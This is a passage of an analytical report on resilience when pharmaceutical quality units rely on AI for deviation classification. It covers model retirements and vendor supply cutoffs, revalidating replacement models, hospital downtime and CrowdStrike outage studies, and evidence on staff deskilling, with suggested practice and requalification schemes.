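- **Stored instructions.** OpenAI will shut down its reusable prompts, instructions that customers store on its servers, on 30 November 2026. A tool that fetches its severity rules from there would stop working even if its model were still running.
- **The test platform.** OpenAI's Evals service, which customers use to test models on sample cases, closes the same day. A plant that ran its acceptance tests there needs to export the results first, because an inspector may ask for them years later.
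- **Adapted models.** Some firms train a provider's model further on their own records. From 6 January 2027, even OpenAI's active customers won't be able to start new training jobs of this kind on its self-serve platform. Existing adapted models will run until OpenAI retires the model underneath, and then the plant would have to find another way to adapt a replacement.

A plant's control over a model also depends on how it accesses the model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that GPT-5.1 left the ChatGPT app on 11 March 2026 but stayed available through the API, the interface that other software uses to call a model. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, business workspaces move to the newest models automatically, though their owners can switch some older ones back on for a limited transition period. A specialist who pastes deviation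 reports into ChatGPT could therefore get suggestions from a new model without anyone at the plant having approved the change. A tool that calls a fixed version through the API would keep using that version until its shutdown date, then fail visibly.

### A vendor cut off from its supplier

Many plants will buy AI as a feature of their quality software, so they will have no contract with the company that runs the model. The dispute over Cursor, a coding program that offers models from several providers, illustrates the risk.

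SpaceX bought Cursor in 2026. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), published by OpenAI on 28 August, announced that OpenAI would end its contract to supply Cursor with models and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. Given its experience with Elon Musk's other companies, OpenAI wasn't confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days. It would supply no new models in the meantime.

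Cursor's customers had no part in OpenAI's departure. They can enter their own OpenAI key, but it restores only chat and agent requests, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). Background agents, automations and the command-line version won't work with it. In quality software, the same limits would let a specialist keep asking the model questions but would stop the step that reads each new deviation and suggests a class.

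Cursor may be barely affected. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI accounts for about 5% of its model traffic, and customers can choose other models. A programmer can switch in a minute because they can test the new model's code by running it, but a plant can't check a severity class that way.

A plant buying quality software should ask which company runs the model, how much notice of a shutdown that company must give the vendor, and whether the vendor must pass that notice on. If the vendor learns of a shutdown 76 days ahead and tells its customers a month later, they get only 46 days' notice.

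### Why a replacement has to be tested again

Under draft Annex 22, a plant must consider retesting after a change, including a switch to a successor model that the provider recommends. The recommendation isn't evidence of how the new model classifies the plant's own deviations.

Replacing a model can distort a plant's trend data even if the new model is as accurate as the old one. Suppose each model classifies 95% of 1,000 deviations correctly. If they make their mistakes on different records, they disagree on 100 records. The plant's trend charts could then show a jump on the day of the switch, for example in the share of major deviations, although nothing in the factory had changed.

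The old model's threshold for "undecided" may also be wrong for the new model. Models produce confidence scores differently, so the same cut-off may send far more cases to people. In the earlier example, ten specialists classify 2.5 records a day each by hand and five with the AI. If the old model returned "undecided" for four of the 40 daily records, the work required 8.8 specialists. If the new model does so for 12 records, it requires 10.4, and the team falls behind even though the AI is running normally.

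The software can quickly run the new model on several hundred old deviations. Testing the reviewers takes longer, because they have to work through planted errors of the kind the new model tends to make. If the quality unit slips two planted errors a day into the normal queue, a test with 100 errors takes 50 working days.

| Case | Notice | Working days | Planted errors reviewed, at two a day |
|---|---|---|---|
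| OpenAI, generally available model | at least 6 months | about 130 | 260 |
| OpenAI, specialised variant | at least 3 months | about 65 | 130 |
| Cursor's OpenAI models | 76 days | 53 | 106 |
| OpenAI, preview model | may be 2 weeks | 10 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none | 0 | 0 |

Twenty errors are too few for a conclusive test. Unless the plant has already tested a substitute, it can therefore be without a model for weeks after the provider's outage ends.

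OpenAI says its notice periods are meant to give customers time for this kind of testing. Six months is enough if a plant starts promptly. A plant that waits until the last six weeks will have 30 working days, time for about 60 planted errors.

### Hospitals without their records

Most studies that measure how outages affect work were done in hospitals, where staff depend on the electronic health record (EHR), which holds patients' histories, orders and results. Hospitals call EHR failures "downtime" and are supposed to have paper procedures ready.

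In *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2017) searched 80,381 reports of patient safety events and found 76 that explicitly involved downtime. In 35 of the 76 (46%), staff had no downtime procedure or didn't follow it. In 21 (28%), they carried out the procedure successfully. Almost half of the 76 events concerned laboratory orders and results, and many involved confusion over which patient a sample or result belonged to.

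Staff write these reports when something has gone wrong, so the 46% doesn't measure how often downtime procedures fail. An outage in which the paper forms worked would usually leave no report. Staff followed the procedure in 21 events that still led to safety reports, so a plant can't assume that following its manual procedure will prevent every problem.

A second study, *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), measured the delay at a 300-bed hospital after a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. In 2016, all systems were down for about 48 hours and came back in stages over the next 48. The laboratory's analysers still ran, but staff copied orders and results by hand. The researchers compared paper records of 293 tests from the outage with thousands of tests from the same period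 a year earlier.

Results took 62% longer on average, or about 20 minutes longer. Eleven of the 15 test types were slower, nine of them significantly, and magnesium tests took 36 minutes longer. The other four were faster, but Larsen and colleagues had too few samples to draw a conclusion from them.

The actual delay was probably longer than the measured one. Staff had to check the printed results for urgent findings and then fax or carry them to the doctors. The procedure required them to record when they reported each result, but they rarely did, so the measured time ends when the analysis finished. The hospital couldn't reconstruct when its doctors received the results, even though it had met the relevant regulations, kept disaster plans on file and run some drills in the laboratory.

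Other studies found milder effects. A review, *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, cites a comparison in which patients exposed to downtime spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital after surgery. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* found that staff in Swedish emergency departments had a much heavier workload during the breakdown, but the effect on crowding varied. Its data came partly from paper records kept during the breakdown, which may differ from normal electronic data.

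### Planned downtime

Hospitals that prepare for an outage can do much better. A health district in Sydney had to switch off its records system for about eight hours in May 2022 to change how it stores time. In *What Goes Up, Must Come Down*, its staff describe weekly planning meetings from March, extra people on duty, and a start at 10 pm on a Friday, when they expected less activity. They judged the shutdown a success, though they were evaluating their own procedure and had chosen a quiet time for it.

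Some of their preparations would suit a plant. At least every six months, randomly chosen staff have to find the paper kit, log in to the backup system and look up medicines. The kits include laminated examples of completed medication charts because some clinicians have never filled one in. The backup computers hold the last seven days of data for current patients. Staff check these computers daily and found that the backup failed to update on one of them about once a week, which they would otherwise not have discovered until an outage.

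A plant that exports a list of old deviations for its manual fallback should check the list in the same way. The list also needs to go back much further than seven days, since a specialist looking for recurring faults may need years of records.

Reconciliation afterwards took a lot of work. After a one-night outage, the district plans on a doctor and a pharmacist each spending two to three hours updating a busy ward's medication charts, and 30 to 45 minutes on a ward that uses fewer medicines.

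Another hospital gave its staff a separate emergency system for prescriptions during 90 minutes of planned downtime, starting at 2 am. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* reports that staff issued 22 prescriptions, which took an average of just under 19 minutes each to complete. That was a light load for a hospital with 1,936 inpatients, so the test shows that the fallback worked but not that it could handle a normal day's prescriptions.

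### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Technicians couldn't repair them remotely and had to work on each machine by hand.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025) measured the outage's effect on US hospitals from outside their networks. They were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses every three hours to detect ransomware, and the data connections of hospital record systems every two and a half hours. They counted a hospital as disrupted if far fewer of its addresses than usual responded or if its record system's connection stopped responding.

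By this measure, the update disrupted 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). The researchers classed 239 of the 1,098 affected services they looked at as directly concerned with patients, such as access to scans or records. The median downtime was 5.1 hours for the 52 organisations whose record connections failed. In the address scans, 58% of affected services recovered within six hours, while 7.8% took more than 48.

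The scans can't show whether doctors had found a way to keep working, and Tully and colleagues had no data on harm to patients. The 5.1-hour figure is rough because the scans were more than two hours apart. But the study covers outages at hundreds of hospitals, whereas most downtime research describes a single hospital.

Outside hospitals, the outage briefly shut down some factories, and several of the largest US laboratory companies had delays or couldn't process results. A medicines plant that didn't use CrowdStrike's software could still have been affected if a contract laboratory failed to deliver its test results on time.

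The main difficulty with manual fallback is that a single update can disable the AI tool, the record system and the computers that hold the fallback documents. A plant that kept its decision tree and exported deviation list on another Windows machine with the same security software would have lost access to those too that morning. Printed copies, or a device with different software, would have remained usable.

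When a successful cyberattack forces a hospital onto downtime procedures, the downtime lasts more than 24 days on average and costs about US$10 million, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike incident. That is longer than the Fable 5 suspension, and the hospital loses access to its records as well as the AI.

### What carries over to quality records

The delays measured in hospitals matter less in a plant. A magnesium result that arrives 36 minutes late may affect a patient's treatment, but a deviation can wait that long without harm. Even the shortest legal deadline for reporting a problem, three working days for a field alert, is far longer than the median outage in the CrowdStrike study. A five-hour outage would rarely cause a missed deadline unless the deadline fell that afternoon. But losing a system for several weeks uses up that extra time,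 so withdrawn models and attacks are a greater threat to a plant than ordinary outages.

Hospital downtime also removes more than an AI outage does. The hospital staff lost access to patients' histories and test ordering, whereas the capsule plant's specialists would still have the deviation record, the machine log and the search function, if these don't depend on the AI. The hospital figures therefore probably overstate the disruption when only the AI fails, and are a better guide for a plant that has lost its whole record system.

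In that case the record-keeping problems are almost the same. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, a study of Austrian pathology laboratories, points out that downtime removes the software's checks just as staff start copying data by hand. They make more errors, and the system catches fewer of them. Missing times like those at the ransomware-hit hospital would be more serious in a quality record, because the firm may have to prove what day it learned of a defect.

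Sometimes missing records stop work altogether. When ransomware hit the general hospital in Dax, France, the sterilisation service lost its digital tracking. According to *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, staff could no longer verify which equipment was sterile, and the hospital cancelled operations. The instruments may well have been sterile. A medicines plant would have the same problem with a finished batch if it couldn't retrieve the batch record for review. Staff can classify a new deviation on paper, but they can't recreate last month's temperature log by hand, so the plant needs a separate copy of its existing records as well as a manual procedure for new ones.

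## Whether staff can still do the work without the AI

The backlog formulas assumed that ten specialists could still classify 25 records a day by hand after years of working with the AI. That may be too optimistic, because experienced specialists may lose the skill and people who joined after the AI arrived may never have learned it. Researchers study skill loss by comparing the same people's unaided work before and after they start using AI, and they study learning by comparing people who learned a task with AI to people who learned it without.

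### Colonoscopy on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Doctors differ in how many they find, so clinics track the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. For a separate trial, the software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when the doctors were getting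 used to the tool.

The 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before they had AI. After they had it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations (22.4%) on days when they worked without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations. A clinic that compared only its days with and without AI after adopting the tool would credit it with a gain of about three points, although its doctors had done at least as well before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the same effect has inflated the apparent benefit of AI in some randomised trials. A plant would make this mistake if it waited until its specialists were using the tool to measure their unaided error rate.

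### Other explanations for the fall

Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres more room for other patients, and they did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argued that the heavier workload could have lowered detection even if AI had no effect. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months; they may instead have changed their habits.

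The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result.

Chance may also have exaggerated the fall at some centres, because centres with an unusually good first period tend to drop back in the second (regression to the mean). In the published counts, the two centres that started highest fell by 8.4 and 12.1 points, and the other two by 0.8 and 3.8 points. But regression to the mean should also have pushed the low centres up, and neither rose, so it can't easily account for the whole fall.

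Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, so the missed growths may have been mostly the less dangerous ones. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the true rate could have changed by half without the study showing it.

In a survey of US health workers cited by Scientific American, 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* found only this one study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost any.

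### Contrary results from 2026

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

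| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced group, though, the interval around the result includes a fall of about five points, close to the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all seven were gaining experience throughout, which could hide a loss.

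Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days of the same week or month, while the Norwegians had stopped using it entirely. If so, the loss may fade after people stop using the tool. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did not find more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it much.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI held steady over the three years after AI was introduced, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial on the study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

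The Polish study is closer to the first morning of an outage at a plant, when specialists expect a suggestion and don't get one, while the Norwegian trial is closer to a model being withdrawn for months. If unaided skill does recover with use, a one-day drill tests the team when that skill is near its lowest, and the backlog in a long outage would grow a little more slowly than the drill results would lead planners to expect.

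### Learning a task with AI

Experiments on learning usually give one group AI during practice and then test everyone without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Those who learned with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. A group of trials from 2026, with 1,222 participants, also found that AI improved people's work while they had it and harmed their work after they lost access. In contrast, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that AI access raised later unaided scores in a supervised test of 211 people.

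The review gives effect sizes on much the same scale as the meta-analyses of people working with AI. If scores follow a bell curve, each effect size can be converted into the percentage of the group without AI who would outscore the average person who learned with it. That percentage is 50% when there is no effect.

| Experiment | Effect on later unaided scores | Learners without AI who beat the average AI learner | Who learned most with AI |
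|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | −0.74 | 77% | People who stayed engaged instead of delegating |
| Trials with 1,222 participants | −0.42 | 66% | People who asked for hints instead of solutions |
| Contractor and Reyes | +0.27 | 39% | People who asked for explanations instead of finished text |

The last column is the most useful for a plant but also the least certain, because participants chose for themselves whether to ask for hints or solutions. Those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn anyway.

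Part of the positive result may not be learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that one study session without AI raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and that AI access added about a quarter of that. A smaller gain remained a week later. But students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test.

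Work done with AI can look good while the person learns little. In a 2025 experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 people, ChatGPT raised essay scores but made no detectable difference to what participants knew afterwards. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, and people who hadn't asked solved 3.86. The researchers randomised only the cost of help, so the people who asked may have been weaker solvers to begin with. Even so, people systematically performed better with AI than they could alone shortly afterwards.

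Evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 programmers from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a practice site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI. Among most users, a pattern in the practice records that the researchers associate with using AI as a substitute for practice was linked to slower skill growth. There was no such link among programmers on the rosters of two elite competitions that test people without AI. The researchers interpret this to mean that such competitions admit people who learned from AI and screen out people who used it instead of practising. These findings are correlational, and elite programmers differ from the rest in many other ways.

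### Trainees in the quality unit

A quality specialist learns to investigate largely by drafting investigations. At the capsule plant, a trainee might blame the operator for the overheated pellets, and a senior colleague might send the draft back asking how many hours the coating machine had run since its last inspection. After a few dozen such corrections, the trainee asks that question unprompted. If the AI writes the first draft and already mentions running hours, the trainee tidies the wording and never makes the mistake that a senior colleague would have corrected.

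A trainee who has only edited AI output has no earlier skill to recover, as an experienced but rusty specialist does, and has to learn the task from the beginning, possibly during an outage and from colleagues who are busy with the queue.

The loss grows as people retire. Suppose that one of the ten specialists on the earlier team, which receives 40 records a day, leaves each year and is replaced by a newcomer trained with the AI. Experienced specialists classify 2.5 records a day without the AI, and suppose newcomers classify 1.5.

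| Years after the AI arrives | Records a day by hand | Backlog after five days without AI | Working days to clear | Tolerable outage for field alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 7.5 | 3.3 working days |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 10 | 2 working days |
| 10 | 15 | 125 | 12.5 | 1.2 working days |

The company has not cut any jobs, and on ordinary days the team still handles 50 records with the AI. The newcomers' speed is an invented figure, and the real gap could be smaller for severity classes, where staff can rely heavily on a decision tree, and could well be larger for root causes. By year ten, the plant would also have nobody left who learned the job by hand and could teach it.

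### Reviewing work one can't do

Staff who lose skill become worse at reviewing the AI's work as well as at doing the work themselves. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment with dermatology questions, physicians overruled a wrong AI answer only when their own first answer had been right. Physicians whose first answer was also wrong never reached the right one.

If the capsule plant's catch rate fell by about a fifth, as the Polish detection rate did, it would drop from 70% to 55%. In the worked example with 1,000 deviations and 50 wrong suggestions, about 32 errors would then enter the record, compared with 30 under the old manual process. The tool would go from improving the record to making it slightly worse, and the approval log would not show the change. Colonoscopy is very different from deviation handling, so this figure only illustrates how small a decline could cancel the tool's benefit.

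Some checks would survive, such as comparing a duration with the log. Noticing a missing batch takes someone who has run that search before.

### Keeping the skill in use

Experts responding to the Polish study called for regular practice without AI, along with training and performance monitoring, The Decoder reported. The Polish doctors had in effect been getting such practice, because they did nearly half of their examinations in the second period without AI, but their unaided detection still fell. The study did not compare them with doctors who had AI every day, who might have declined further, and the AI-free days were part of a trial and not meant as training. Still, the result suggests that switching the tool off now and then may not be enough to maintain skills.

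A plant can give its staff a lot of practice without AI and still keep up with incoming records. If each of the ten specialists works one day in ten without AI, the team's capacity falls from 50 records a day to 47.5, still above the 40 that arrive. Each specialist gets about 25 days of practice a year, far more than four drills would give. However, the backlog from a five-day outage then takes ten working days to clear instead of 7.5.

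Blind parallel decisions give specialists practice and measure their unaided skill. The specialist classifies a record without seeing the AI suggestion, and the software then compares the two. Budzyń and colleagues list "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people think for themselves before accepting a machine's answer, among the remedies worth studying. Doing this on one record in ten would take about 0.8 of a specialist's time and produce roughly 100 unaided classifications per person per year. A senior specialist would have to settle disagreements, because the AI's classification can't be assumed correct. Misclassified records should also go back to the person who made the error, with the reason, because the exercise would otherwise do little to build skill.

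Good manufacturing practice already includes a form of periodic requalification for people who inspect injectable medicines by eye. Paragraph 8.31 of PIC/S's *Annex 1 Manufacture of sterile medicinal products* (2023) calls for them to qualify at least once a year. The EU's text differs only in minor wording, according to the trade article *PIC/S also publishes revised Annex 1 (Manufacture of Sterile Medicinal Products)*. The test uses samples from the firm's defect library, a collection of all known kinds of defect. It must account for worst cases such as fatigue, line speed and awkward container sizes, and it includes an eyesight check.

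A plant could build the same kind of test from closed deviations, using classifications that two senior specialists agreed on and including some critical cases that rarely turn up in daily work. Specialists would take it without the AI, separately from the planted-error test of their reviewing. The hardest time to work without the AI might be the end of a night shift with a full queue. Thirty cases would quickly identify someone who now gets one in five wrong, since that person would average six mistakes, but they would be too few to distinguish an error rate of 3% from one of 6%.

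However, this precedent doesn't require anyone to keep inspecting by eye once a firm has moved to machines. Paragraph 8.31 covers operators who perform the inspection. Under paragraph 8.32, machines should do at least as well as manual inspection, and staff should challenge them with sample defects before each start-up and at intervals during the batch. A quality unit that copied the rule for its AI tool would have to add an unaided test for staff who normally only review its output.

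The timing of checks is also debatable. In *A View on the Revised Annex 1 Requirements on Visual Inspection Processes*, Burazer, Artau and colleagues at companies including Takeda and Sanofi warn that repeated challenges in mid-batch could mix defective samples with real product. They would run extra challenges after events such as a breakdown or unplanned maintenance. For a quality unit, the equivalent events would be a new model version, a revised severity procedure or the end of a long outage. Annex 1 gives no data on whether a year is the right interval for inspectors, so there is little reason to assume it suits specialists who classify deviations.

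Trainees need a different arrangement because they have no skill yet to maintain. The plant could keep the drafting function switched off for them until they pass the unaided test. Until then, the AI could comment on a trainee's own draft or prompt the trainee to consider which other batches went through the machine. This is closer to the hints and explanations that were associated with better learning in the experiments. Participants in those experiments chose how to use the AI, so it is plausible but unproven that this arrangement would help trainees learn. The plant could easily check by comparing trainees' unaided scores with those of colleagues who learned the job before the AI was introduced.
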